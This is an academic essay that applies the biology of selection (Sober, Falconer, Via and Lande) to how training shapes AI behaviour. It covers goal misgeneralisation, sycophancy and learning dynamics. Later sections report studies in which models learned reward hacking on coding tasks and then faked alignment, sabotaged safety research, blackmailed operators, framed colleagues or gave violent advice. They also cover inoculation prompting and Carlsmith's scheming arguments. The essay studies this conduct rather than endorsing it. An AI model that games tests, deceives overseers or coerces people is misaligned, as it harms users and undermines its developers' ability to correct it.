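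Sober adds that geneticists can separate traits that always occur together in nature. With two genes, for example, they can disable one, then the other, then both, and compare how well the animals do.

Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini object that this makes selection-for a matter of definition. If "selected for" just means "caused reproductive success", they argue, then saying that a trait was selected for cannot explain its success. But what needs explaining is why the trait is common now. It may be common because it helped earlier animals to reproduce, because of chance, or because it accompanied some other useful trait. Only the first explanation involves selection for the trait.

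An experiment can show which effect was selected for in CoinRun too. If the coin is in the middle of a level, the program gives the reward there and nothing at the wall. So reaching the coin earned the reward in training, and running right succeeded because it led to the coin. In Sober's terms, running right was an adaptation for getting the coin. Unlike the idle colour inside Godfrey-Smith's animals, running right was how the agent got the coin. The agent kept running right after this stopped being a reliable way to get it.

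The replies to Fodor are therefore right about the history, but they can't be used to predict how the agent will behave when the coin moves. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini had a point here, because training cannot respond to a difference that never occurs in it.

They thought artificial selection was easier to interpret because we can ask breeders what they were selecting for. Someone who built CoinRun to teach an agent to collect coins would say they were selecting for coin collection. The program did reward collecting the coin, but the agent pursued something else. Knowing what the developers wanted is therefore not enough to determine what the model learned.

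### When the score depends on both effects

The colour inside Godfrey-Smith's animals makes no difference to the predator. A rater, by contrast, may like both agreement and truth. The table gives the reward for four kinds of response under five possible scoring rules:

| Response | Agreement only | Truth only | Weighted sum | Both required | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with a true opinion | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
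| Agrees with a false opinion | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| Corrects a false opinion | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |
| Disputes a true opinion | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If every opinion in training is true, only the top and bottom rows occur, and all five rules give the same rewards. We can find out which rule the raters follow by showing them responses to false opinions. If they follow the weighted sum, agreement and truth both contributed to the rewards in training, in a ratio of 6 to 4, and the disposition to agree was selected for both effects. Such raters value truth, but they would still score agreeing with a false opinion higher than correcting it.

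The other mixed rules are harder to describe. If the raters require both effects, removing either one removes the whole reward, so asking how much each contributed makes no more sense than asking how much of a fire was due to the match and how much to the oxygen. If either effect is enough, removing just one changes nothing, so someone who tested them one at a time might conclude that neither mattered. Experiments can reveal the full scoring rule, but the rule may not single out one effect as the one selected for.

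Sometimes the rule does not cover the case. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then tested it in mazes containing a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, excluding trials where it had to pass through the line to get there. In training, the target had always been both yellow and a line, so the rewards did not specify what a red line or a yellow gem should earn. The agent's choice of colour over shape therefore came from how it learned, not from a difference in reward.

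### What is the frog snapping at?

Philosophers have long debated a similar problem about frogs, which, like the toad described earlier, respond to small, dark, moving things. Where frogs evolved, these were mostly flies and other edible insects. Fodor argued that we cannot tell from the history of selection whether a frog is making a mistake when it snaps at a lead pellet. As long as small, dark, moving things were flies, a frog that was after flies would have eaten as well as one that was after small, dark, moving things.

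Neander bases her answer on what the frog's visual system itself does. It helps to feed the frog by responding to size, darkness and movement, so on her view its function is to detect small, dark, moving things, and the system is working properly when the frog snaps at a pellet. Millikan looks instead at what she calls the consumers of a signal, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as the systems that use it to perform their own functions. The systems that catch and digest the frog's prey can do their job only if there is food where the signal directs them, so Millikan concludes that the signal represents food and misrepresents the pellet.

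Both descriptions can fit the same history, because they refer to different steps in one causal chain. The encyclopedia discusses Fred Dretske's example of ocean bacteria that contain tiny magnets. The magnets direct them towards magnetic north and so down into low-oxygen sediment, where they can live. If there was selection for finding this sediment, there was also selection for following the magnetic field, since that is how the bacteria found it. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them upwards to their death.

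Neander and Millikan were writing about animals, but we can extend their approaches to trained systems. Neander's approach favours describing the CoinRun agent's behaviour as running right, which it still does well after the coin has moved. Millikan's favours describing it as getting the coin, which the agent fails to do whenever it runs past the coin. For the assistant, Neander's approach favours describing the disposition as affirming whatever opinion a message contains, while Millikan's favours describing it as winning approval. Neander's descriptions are more useful for predicting what a system will do in a new setting, while Millikan's better explain why training produced the behaviour.

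### Models that fit the training data equally well

The effect that earned the reward does not determine which disposition a model learns. In 2020, D'Amour and colleagues described a more general form of this problem, called underspecification, in which many models may fit the same training data equally well but behave differently in use. Langosco and colleagues observe that CoinRun was underspecified in this sense, because training did not determine which features of the screen led to reward. The result therefore depended on the algorithm's inductive biases, which are its tendencies to learn some patterns more easily than others.

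Such a bias can arise in a very simple reward model that predicts the rater's score as a weighted sum of two signals, one for agreement and one for truth. Suppose raters care only about truth, but every opinion in training is true. Both signals are then present when the score is 1 and absent when it is 0. Agreement is probably easier to detect in a text than truth, so let the agreement signal have strength 3 and the truth signal strength 1.

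Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the strength of its signal. If both weights start at zero, the weight for agreement is always three times the weight for truth, and training ends when they reach 0.3 and 0.1. The prediction for agreeing with a true opinion is then 3 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.1 = 1, which is exactly right.

When a user states a false opinion, however, this model predicts a score of 0.9 for agreeing and 0.1 for correcting the user, whereas the raters would have given 0 and 1. A model with a weight of 0 for agreement and 1 for truth would have fitted the training data just as well and predicted the raters' scores here. An assistant trained with the faulty reward model would learn to agree with false opinions, although the raters had no bias towards agreement.

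Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn substitutes for the intended goal when the substitutes involve simpler features or provide more frequent feedback. In one of their games, an agent earned rewards only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, so collecting every key made sense. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless, but the agent still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest.

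A model's initial behaviour matters too. Suppose that an agent at first runs right in 30% of attempts, heads for the coin in 10%, and does nothing useful in 60%. The coin is always at the end, so running right and heading for the coin both earn 1, while the useless attempts earn 0. When training has reduced the useless attempts to 1%, the shares are as follows:

| Behaviour | At the start | After training with the natural gradient | After training with the plain gradient |
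|---|---|---|---|
| Runs right | 30% | 74% | 95% |
| Heads for the coin | 10% | 25% | 4% |
| Nothing useful | 60% | 1% | 1% |

As in the idealised mixtures that Barzdukas and colleagues analysed, the plain gradient favours whichever successful behaviour was more common at first, while the natural gradient keeps their ratio at 3 to 1. Under the plain gradient, heading for the coin becomes rarer, even though it never gets less reward than running right. Like the earlier formulas, this calculation assumes that the behaviours are independent, which may not be true in a real network.

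### What more varied training can settle

Training can favour one of two effects over the other only if it includes cases where one occurs without the other and the score depends on which one occurs. Other kinds of variety do not help. CoinRun's 100,000 levels had many different layouts, but the coin was always in the same position relative to the end. For the simple reward model, even a few false opinions would make 0 and 1 the only weights that fit all the data. If false opinions were rare, though, gradient descent might take a long time to reach those weights.

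A little variation in training is not always enough to stop an agent from relying on where its goal usually is. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese in the test, the agent went to the corner anyway. They then trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner. The larger the region, the better the agents did when the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, but they still relied on its usual location until the region was quite large.

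Rare cases have little effect on an agent's average reward. The title of *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, a 2025 paper that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites, suggests a way to give them more weight. An agent's regret on a level is the best possible reward minus the reward it gets, and a minimax approach tries to minimize the largest regret. If the coin moves in 2% of levels, an agent that always runs right has a low average regret. But it loses the whole reward on any level where it misses the coin, so its largest regret is as high as it can be.

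Researchers now also discuss goal misgeneralisation in language models. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) groups it with the finding that training a language model on a narrow subject can make it misbehave much more widely. The main difficulty with language models is often finding a score that distinguishes between the effects. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of failures in agents built on language models, warns that training on feedback may reward appearing correct instead of succeeding at the task. In a long task, even a small difference between the intended and learned objectives can affect many actions before anyone detects it.

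If raters judge only by appearance, more varied answers will make training favour looking right over being right even more clearly, because the raters will score a wrong answer that looks right above a right answer that looks wrong. Developers need another check, such as running a program the model has written. They can also use process reward models, which score the intermediate steps of a solution as well as the result. But *Trustworthy Agentic AI* points out that the evidence for these models comes mainly from mathematics. It shows that they can help with steps that can be checked individually, but not that they can detect an agent pursuing the wrong objective throughout a long task.

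Even with a reliable score, each new kind of case rules out only some of the policies the model could learn. Suppose the company adds faulty algebra to the assistant's training, and an automatic check penalises agreement with it, so that always agreeing no longer earns the highest score. If all the other opinions in training are true, the assistant could still earn full marks either by agreeing only with what is true or by correcting algebra and agreeing with everything else. Adding false medical opinions would separate these two policies, but not others that differ only on subjects the company had not thought of. Developers can test for the differences they anticipate. Where training does not distinguish between the remaining policies, which one the model learns depends on what it tended to do beforehand and which patterns it learns most easily.

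## How does selection in one environment change behaviour in another?

Animal breeders often choose parents in one environment for flocks that will live in another. For example, a breeder might keep sheep on rich lowland pasture and breed from the heaviest, although most of their descendants will graze on a poor hill farm. This usually changes the sheep's weight on the hill too, even though the breeder never compares sheep there. Biologists call this a correlated response, which is a change in one trait caused by selection on another trait, or on the same trait in another environment.

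### One trait in two environments

Falconer (1952), in *The Problem of Environment and Selection*, treated performance in two environments as two different traits with a genetic correlation between them. Weight on the pasture is then one trait and weight on the hill is another. If a breeder selects in environment X, the expected change in environment Y after one generation is, in today's notation,

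CR = i · hX · hY · rG · sY

- CR is the correlated response, the change in the average of the trait in Y.
- i is the intensity of selection. It measures how far the chosen parents are above the average in X, in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread.
- hX and hY are the square roots of the trait's heritability in each environment. Heritability is the share of the variation that comes from the kind of genetic differences that parents pass on predictably.
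- rG is the genetic correlation, between −1 and 1. It is positive if the genes that make a sheep heavy on the pasture also tend to make it heavy on the hill.
- sY is the standard deviation of the trait in Y.

Suppose i is 1, hX and hY are both 0.7, and weight on the hill has a standard deviation of 10 kilograms. With a genetic correlation of 0.5, the next generation will be 2.45 kilograms heavier on the hill, and with a correlation of −0.5 it will be 2.45 kilograms lighter, even though the breeder chose the heaviest animals. Selecting on the hill itself would give a direct response of i · hY² · sY, or 4.9 kilograms.

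Falconer asked whether breeders should select animals in the environment where they will live or in one that brings out the trait better. If selection is equally intense in both, the gain from selecting in the other environment (the correlated response) divided by the gain from selecting where the animals will live (the direct response) is rG · hX / hY. Here rG is the genetic correlation between the trait in the two environments, and hX and hY are the square roots of its heritability in the other environment and where the animals will live. If rG is 0.5, hX is 0.9 on the pasture and hY is 0.4 on the hill, selecting on the pasture would add 1.8 kilograms on the hill, while selecting on the hill would add 1.6. Falconer thought that such cases would be rare, and that only a much higher expected heritability could justify selecting elsewhere.

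Selection in one environment can also change animals' plasticity, meaning their sensitivity to the environment. Falconer, in *Selection in different environments*, cites a rule from Jinks and Connolly that upward selection in a bad environment reduces this sensitivity, and so does downward selection in a good one. Suppose the sheep average 70 kilograms on the pasture and 50 on the hill. With the first set of numbers above, a genetic correlation of 0.5 and the same spread in both places, selecting heavy sheep on the hill raises the averages to 72.45 on the pasture and 54.9 on the hill, so the gap shrinks from 20 kilograms to 17.55. Selecting heavy sheep on the pasture widens it to 22.45.

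### A common environment and a rare one

Via and Lande (1985), in *Genotype-Environment Interaction and the Evolution of Phenotypic Plasticity*, extended Falconer's idea to populations that meet both environments. Each animal lives in only one of them, but the animals all interbreed. In the simplest version of the model, the average of the trait in environment 2 changes by

Δz̄₂ = q · G₂₁ · D₁ / P₁ + (1 − q) · G₂₂ · D₂ / P₂

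Here q is the share of animals in environment 1, and P₁ and P₂ are the variances of the trait in each environment. D₁ and D₂ are the changes selection makes to the trait's average within a generation. G₂₂ is the genetic variance of the trait in environment 2, and G₂₁ is the genetic covariance between the two environments. The first term is the correlated response to selection in environment 1, and the rest is the direct response. If every animal lives in environment 1, the direct response disappears and the equation reduces to the formula for CR.

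When one environment is rare, the correlated response can outweigh the direct response. Suppose 90% of the sheep live on the pasture and 10% on the hill, and the breeder selects equally strongly for weight in both places. With the earlier numbers and a genetic correlation of −0.5, the direct response adds 0.49 kilograms to weight on the hill and the correlated response removes 2.205 kilograms. The sheep become about 1.7 kilograms lighter on the hill, even though selection there favours heavier sheep. Hill weight would rise only if more than a third of the flock lived on the hill.

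Via and Lande show that this kind of maladaptation is usually temporary if an intermediate value of the trait is best in each environment. As the population approaches the best value for the common environment, selection there weakens, and the population can then adapt to the rare one. It eventually reaches both values, though this may take a very long time, unless the genetic correlation is exactly 1 or −1, the genetic variation runs out, or plasticity itself reduces fitness.

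This requires some animals to live in the rare environment. Via and Lande point out that selection in an environment cannot act on a form of the trait that animals do not express there. If no sheep live on the hill, hill weight can change only as a correlated response, and selection cannot correct it. Draghi and Whitlock (2012) note that an organism's plastic response to a new environment may make it more or less likely to persist there. More generally, training does not select for or against dispositions that a system never expresses during training, though it may still change them indirectly.

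### How one training step affects other inputs

Neural networks have a counterpart to the correlated response, because the same weights process every input. Let f(x) be one of the model's outputs for input x, such as the score for a particular word, and let ∇f(x) be the gradient of that output. After one small training step on x, the output for another input x′ changes by approximately

Δf(x′) = −η · g · [∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)]

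where η is the learning rate and g is how fast the loss rises with the output at x. The expression in square brackets is the inner product of the two gradients: multiply them weight by weight, then add up the results. The function that gives this inner product for every pair of inputs is called the neural tangent kernel.

Take a model with two weights, a learning rate of 0.1 and g = −1, so that training pushes the output at x upwards. If the gradient at x is (2, 1), the step adds 0.2 to one weight and 0.1 to the other. The effect on other inputs depends on their own gradients:

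| Input | Gradient | Inner product with the gradient at x | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| x, the training input | (2, 1) | 5 | +0.5 |
| An input that uses the weights similarly | (1, 1) | 3 | +0.3 |
| An unrelated input | (1, −2) | 0 | 0 |
| An input that uses them in the opposite way | (−1, 0) | −2 | −0.2 |

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) derives a version of this formula for the probabilities a language model gives to words. The paper illustrates it with a small network that recognises handwritten digits. When the network trains on a picture of a 4, it also gives the answer "4" a higher probability for pictures of a 9, because the two digits look alike. Its predictions for pictures of dissimilar digits hardly change.

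They then fine-tuned language models with 410 million to 2.8 billion weights on 5,000 prompts with preferred responses. Every 25 updates, they measured the probabilities of various other responses to 500 of these prompts. Rephrased versions of the preferred response became slightly more likely at first, although they never appeared in training, and so did the responses that people had liked less. Both later became less likely as the preferred response took up more of the total probability. Random strings of words, which had little in common with the training text, became less likely from the start.

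A preferred response to one training prompt also became steadily more likely as a response to other prompts. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this may explain some hallucinations, because the model may answer one question with material from another.

Training against one response can also make another more common, even if the other never earned any reward. Ren and Sutherland tested direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of a preferred response relative to a rejected one. Rephrasings of rejected responses lost probability faster than rephrasings of preferred ones, although the training data contained neither. Almost every response they tracked became less likely, while the words that the model already favoured became much more likely. They call this the squeezing effect. When training pushes down a response that was already improbable, the softmax function shifts most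 of the lost probability to whatever was most probable before.

*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) applies the same analysis to GRPO, where the push depends on a response's advantage. If the assistant gets a high reward for agreeing about a film, the update can therefore also make it more likely to agree about algebra, by an amount that depends on the kernel.

### How far the parallel goes

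We can make the analogy with genetics fairly exact. If we added a little independent random noise to the weights of many copies of the two-weight model, as in evolution strategies, copies with a higher output at x would tend to have a higher output at the similar input too. The covariance between the two outputs would be very nearly the variance of the noise times the inner product of the gradients, so the kernel corresponds to the genetic covariance. Dividing the inner product by the lengths of the two gradients gives the counterpart of rG, about 0.95 for the similar input and −0.89 for the opposed one.

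However, the copies are imaginary. The genetic covariance in a flock describes differences between living sheep, but ordinary training needs no variation among weights. Training also has no obvious counterpart to heritability. Some sheep are heavy because they ate well, so their lambs do not inherit the whole difference, whereas a model keeps every change to its weights.

A single genetic correlation can describe one trait in two environments, but a language model has a score for every word in its vocabulary. So for each pair of inputs, the kernel is a large table that shows how changing any word's score at one input affects every word's score at the other. A single training step may make the assistant more agreeable about algebra and less agreeable about medicine, or change its tone without changing its opinions.

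Both theories also assume that the relations between environments stay roughly constant. Via and Lande justify this by assuming weak selection, a large population and mutations that restore lost variation. Ren and Sutherland assume that training on one input affects the others in fairly stable proportions, and report checking this on digits and language models. But the kernel depends on the weights, which training changes, so a kernel measured at the start may predict the next step well and the result of thousands of steps poorly.

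### Insecure code and emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can change its behaviour far outside that task. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes how Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o only on insecure code. Afterwards the model gave harmful responses to prompts unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make money quickly and argued for eradicating humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. A misaligned model acts against the aims or values its developers intended.

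According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in an openly available coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not arise with secure code, or with insecure code framed as educational. Since the educational examples were also insecure, the wider effect must have depended on the code's apparent purpose as well as the code itself.

Researchers still disagree about why this happens. One explanation is that fine-tuning strengthens a misaligned character that the model could already imitate, somewhat as Alice replaced Bob on questions outside the training set in the experiment by Barzdukas and colleagues. Other explanations involve the intentions that the data imply, or properties of the training process. Domingues and colleagues point out that these explanations are hard to test against each other because each rests on different models and datasets.

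In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence that similarity between inputs matters, as the kernel formula would suggest. They recorded activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes a prompt. Where the activations for training and test prompts overlapped more, fine-tuning tended to shift them more similarly. The researchers could also use activations from before fine-tuning to predict how well aligned the model's answers to particular test prompts would be afterwards. But activations are not gradients, so this supports the parallel only indirectly.

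The size of the effect varies enormously. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight openly available models on thirteen datasets that were meant to cause emergent misalignment. They then tested for eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, discrimination and dangerous advice, using 3,202 test items. For each fine-tuned model, they left out the items on the subject of its training data, so that a model trained on bad medical advice, for instance, could not count as broadly misaligned just for giving more of it. They measured the shift in each behaviour as

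shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If the rate of deception rises from 20% to 60%, the shift is 0.5. The average shift over all behaviours and datasets was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, 0.306 for Llama-3.3-70B and only 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to model size. For twelve of the datasets, the researchers also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers. These models hardly changed, so the bad answers caused the shift rather than fine-tuning itself.

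Fine-tuning on insecure code had little effect in this study. The models gave misaligned answers at an average rate of 0.00 on the eight questions that most researchers have used since the original experiment, although the wider tests found a shift of 0.18 in discrimination. Models fine-tuned on bad mathematics answers also scored 0.00 on the eight questions, but they showed a shift of 0.31 in deception. The correlated responses to a narrow training set can thus be specific, and a short list of questions can miss them.

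The study did not include GPT-4o, so these results do not refute the original finding. It also trained each model only once on each dataset. The training adjusted a small set of added weights, which may have had little effect on Qwen3.8-27B because of its unusual architecture. Ministral-3-14B lost 6.67 percentage points on tests of ability, so part of its large shift may reflect a loss of competence.

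*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) produced misalignment by narrow fine-tuning, and at first a few good examples seemed to remove it almost at once. Most of that quick recovery depended on the length of the responses in the training data. With equal lengths, the models went through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. A superficial feature that training and test inputs share can therefore carry a change in behaviour from one to the other, or make that change seem to reverse.

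### From cheating on tests to wider misbehaviour

The insecure-code experiments used supervised training, which selects responses only figuratively. Reinforcement learning provides a clearer example of a correlated response to selection. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues reported one from the kind of training developers use for their products. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), the models practised on coding tasks with loopholes and learned reward hacking, which means collecting the reward without doing the task. The models then also pretended to be aligned, sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals.

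Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment on a smaller scale, using GRPO to train Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 103 programming problems. They had made the tests incorrect, so an honest solution might not pass. The model could still succeed by ending the program before any test ran, or by recognising the test inputs and returning the expected outputs. Its instructions contained hints about these tricks, which made it more likely to try them early enough for training to reward them.

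The misalignment tests consist of a range of simulated conversations and two specific scenarios. In one scenario, the model learns that its operators are about to install a system that could detect misalignment, and it has information it could use for blackmail. In the other, it works for a trading firm that will expand its use of AI if one more human manager breaks the rules, so the model could benefit by framing a colleague. The overall score is the average of ten measures, on a scale from 0 to 1.

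By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so almost every time. Their misalignment had risen as they cheated more, although nothing in the programming tasks rewarded blackmail or framing anyone. The five final models had misalignment scores between 0.25 and 0.36. There was no such rise in runs where the model never learned to cheat, or in training on a version of the tasks without loopholes.

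Learning to cheat on one task can also make a model cheat more on others. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes experiments in which Pin-Yu Chen and colleagues trained models on four tasks with different loopholes. Models that had learned one exploit could often apply it to new tasks or discover other exploits faster. "Student" models trained on the outputs of a cheating "teacher" also cheated more. The teacher's cheating had earned it rewards, but the students learned to cheat by imitation, without being rewarded for it.

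### Telling the model that the hack is allowed

MacDiarmid and colleagues largely prevented the wider misalignment without preventing the cheating. They used a technique called inoculation prompting, in which the model's instructions during training said that reward hacking was acceptable. Jose and Stastny used similar instructions, and their models also learned to cheat but had misalignment scores close to those of models that never learned to cheat. In terms of the breeding example, the instructions left the direct response in place and reduced the correlated one.

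However, Jose and Stastny report that Golechha and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2026 and found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting in the models they tested.

Jose and Stastny also tried to give the model the same message before reinforcement learning, by training it on about 56,000 documents they had generated, which presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model then described hacking favourably, even when someone argued against it. Yet after it learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than the models without this training, with scores between 0.37 and 0.55 in four runs. Part of the difference might come from the documents themselves, which made the model more prone to blackmail before any reinforcement learning. But the difference remained when the researchers left out the blackmail scenario.

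In another test, Jose and Stastny used documents that linked reward hacking to particular ethical views, and the models that later learned to cheat did adopt those views. They conclude that such documents can create a new association but do not easily override an existing one, such as the link between cheating and being a bad character. A model's statements about a behaviour are therefore weak evidence of what else will change when training rewards that behaviour.

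Inoculation plausibly works, at least in supervised training, by reducing the pressure on the weights to change in ways that would also affect ordinary conversations. Wichers and colleagues, one of two groups that introduced the method in 2025 in papers with the main title *Inoculation Prompting*, found that instructions which bring out the unwanted behaviour more strongly before training leave less of it after training. This fits the way supervised learning works. The push towards a target response is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the response's probability, so instructions that raise p from 0.1 to 0.8 cut the initial push from 0.9 to 0.2.

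*Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that instructions meant to bring out unwanted behaviour often failed to do so, perhaps because the models refused harmful requests. An instruction to play "a villainous and wicked advisor" worked better.

Inoculation also does not prevent a model from learning the behaviour. Tan and colleagues (*Inoculation Prompting*, 2025) fine-tuned models on insecure code with an instruction to be malicious. The models seemed normal without that instruction, but the misalignment returned when they were told that they were evil. Telling them that they wrote insecure code, or even instructing them to write secure code, also produced some misalignment.

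*Conditional misalignment* (2026) found the same pattern with two other remedies: mixing harmless examples into the training data and fine-tuning on good behaviour afterwards. The treated models did better on standard tests, but they could still be as broadly misaligned as untreated ones when the prompt contained certain cues, which were hard to predict. The remedies had made the misalignment more plastic, meaning that it depended more on the environment.

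Sometimes training rewards this kind of plasticity directly. In one of the IBM tasks, harmful and harmless prompts were written in different styles, and models learned to comply or not based on the style. Training rewarded that conditional behaviour itself, whereas it never rewarded the hidden misalignment in the inoculated models.

### Caused by selection without being selected for

Suppose a model in Jose and Stastny's experiment learns to cheat on programming tests and then frames a colleague at the imaginary trading firm. Selection helped cause the framing if the model would not have done it without the rewards for cheating. But the model was not selected for the effects of framing people, because no response in training framed anyone, so those effects could not influence any reward. Training would have produced the same weights if framing a colleague led to the model's removal instead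 of its expansion.

In Sober's terms, training selected *for* cheating, because cheating made the programs pass. There was at most selection *of* the disposition to frame colleagues, which spread because it accompanied the disposition to cheat. The inoculated models help show that these are different dispositions, because they cheated successfully without becoming much more misaligned.

Even if a model cheats in one environment and frames people in another because of a single, broader disposition, such as doing whatever brings success regardless of the rules, that disposition would have spread because it made programs pass their tests. Its effects at a trading firm would not help explain why it spread. Via and Lande similarly treat the forms a trait takes in two environments as the same trait when the genetic correlation between them is exactly 1 or −1. The inoculation results suggest that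 cheating and wider misalignment are not connected that tightly under every kind of instruction.

The same reasoning applies to welcome effects. Suppose a company penalises its assistant for agreeing with faulty algebra, and the assistant also stops agreeing with people who mistake a heart problem for indigestion. Some patients may get treatment sooner as a result. But if training included no medical messages, it selected the behaviour of correcting people for its effect on algebra scores, and the benefit to patients is a correlated response.

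Many real training histories will be mixed. For example, they may include a few medical messages among a great deal of algebra. Via and Lande's equation can be used to divide the resulting change into the parts due to selection in each environment. With 90% of the sheep on the pasture and a genetic correlation of 0.5, hill weight rises by 2.695 kilograms in a generation, but only 0.49 kilograms of that, or about 18%, is a direct response to selection on the hill.

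## Can effects that occur only in deployment be what a behaviour was selected for?

The sheep on the hill contribute a direct response because the breeder weighs them before choosing the next parents. If the breeder weighed them only after the last lambs were born, their weights could not have affected which animals bred. Similarly, a model's effects in deployment can help explain its dispositions only if they happened early enough and were connected to the process that kept some dispositions and lost others.

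### A causal test

An effect can be what a behaviour was selected for only if it influenced which dispositions were retained. To test this, we can ask whether the same dispositions would have been retained if the behaviour had lacked the effect and everything else had been the same. Suppose pupils first used the agreeing assistant after its weights were fixed. Even if they had hated being agreed with instead of enjoying it, the weights would have been the same. An effect that comes after the last update and has no way of influencing any update therefore fails the test.

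"Update" has to include decisions about whole models. If pupils like the agreeing assistant so much that the company keeps it and scraps a blunter one, their reactions help to explain why the disposition to agree is still in use, even though they did not shape the assistant's weights.

The influence must also favour the behaviour over its alternatives. Suppose the pupils' subscriptions pay for a larger data centre, where the company trains its next assistant. Agreement has then greatly changed later training, but the extra computers will strengthen whatever behaviour that training rewards, which may be correcting people rather than agreeing with them.

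The effects of this year's assistant can therefore help explain why next year's assistant agrees, but not why this year's does. An effect that occurs only in deployment can still pass the test, as long as a later version learns from it.

### The incentivised episode

A behaviour can be selected only for consequences that fall within what Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) calls the "incentivised episode", the span of time after an action within which training directly punishes a model for ignoring consequences. In Carlsmith's example, training runs from 1 January to 1 July. No update can respond to something an action caused more than six months later, so the incentivised episode is at most six months long. It may be much shorter. If every update depends only on how many gold coins a model collected within ten minutes of acting, the episode lasts ten minutes.

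Developers also use "episode" for any natural unit of training, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. Carlsmith calls this the intuitive episode and warns that it may not match the incentivised one. In the usual design of language models, for example, pre-training rewards computation at one word that helps to predict later words. The incentivised episode is therefore longer than one word, even though a single word might seem the natural unit because the model is scored on one word at a time.

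A model may come to pursue goals that extend beyond the incentivised episode. For example, a model trained to collect coins in ten-minute episodes might learn the goal of collecting as many coins as possible for ever, and get just as much reward as if it cared only about the current episode. It might even get more, if the unlimited goal is simpler and leaves more capacity for finding coins. Training would then favour the unlimited goal because of its effect on the ten-minute count, not because of any coins the model collects a year later. Carlsmith compares this with people who care about what happens in a trillion years, although evolution has been running for only a few billion.

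Raters can also reward or penalise consequences they predict. A doctor might give the assistant a low score for agreeing with a patient that the problem is indigestion, because she expects the patient to put off going to hospital. Carlsmith points out that if her predictions were perfect, the training updates would be the same as if she had waited for the outcome. He still excludes predicted consequences from the incentivised episode, which depends on consequences that have already happened.

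This fits the causal test, because predictions and outcomes can differ. If the doctor is wrong about which answers delay treatment, training will follow her prediction. It selects answers for their effect on her, and patients' health affects training only through what earlier patients taught her to expect. Still, as Carlsmith notes, rewarding predictions is one way that short episodes might produce a model that plans far ahead.

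### An outer loop that favours later benefits

The length of the incentivised episode depends on easily overlooked details of the training procedure. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied systems whose behaviour changes their later inputs. Such a system can improve its score by doing the task better or by making its future inputs easier. They call the incentive to change the inputs "hidden" if the system would not learn to act on it, even with ample training.

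One of their tests is a game in which an agent cooperates or defects in each round. Its reward depends on that choice and on its own choice in the round before:

| Previous round | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 1/2 more in the current round, but cooperating raises the next round's reward by 1. An agent that always cooperates therefore averages 0 per round, while one that always defects averages −1/2.

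Each agent had a single adjustable number that set its probability of defecting. The researchers trained the agents with a policy-gradient method that gave no weight to future rewards, and they almost never learned to cooperate. The benefit of cooperating arrived one round later, so the algorithm credited it to the next choice. This raised the reward for both possible choices by 1, which, like a baseline, left the expected update unchanged. The benefit therefore did not favour cooperation.

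Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, in which many agents learned side by side. After a set number of rounds, the outer loop ranked the agents by their reward in the last round, replaced the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and randomly altered the learning rates. The researchers tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000. With large populations and frequent rankings, agents often cooperated more than they defected, even though the rewards and the inner algorithm had not changed.

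This is partly because an outer loop can cover several rounds, so an agent may benefit from its earlier cooperation before the ranking. However, cooperation also appeared when the ranking took place after every round. The researchers suggest that an agent that cooperates now has probably cooperated in the previous round too, and so tends to rank higher. This can protect cooperation. A lone defector among cooperators earns 1/2, so the outer loop copies it. The copy also earns 1/2 in its first round, because the agent it replaced had cooperated. After that, both defectors earn −1/2 because of their own earlier defections, while the cooperators earn 0, and the outer loop begins to replace the defectors.

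To tell the two explanations apart, the researchers used a different outer loop, a policy-gradient method that maximised total reward over the interval. With this method, agents cooperated only when the interval was longer than one round.

They also tested a remedy called context swapping, which moves each agent to a different copy of the game after every round. Cooperation then fell almost to the level without an outer loop, though it still reached 20% in populations of 10 when agents were ranked after every round. Under context swapping, cooperating still makes the next round's reward larger, but a rival collects that reward, so the effect no longer helps the disposition that caused it.

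An agent can learn to cooperate even without an outer loop. One experiment used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action by averaging the rewards that have followed it. An agent that rarely changes its action usually cooperates right after a round in which it also cooperated, so its estimate for cooperating includes benefits that its previous choice caused. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent learned to cooperate most of the time, although the algorithm gave no weight to future rewards. This happened only when the agent started with an artificial memory of a bad result from defecting and a first round that counted as following cooperation. Otherwise, the agents always learned to defect. Even so, developers cannot establish the incentivised episode just by checking that an algorithm ignores future rewards.

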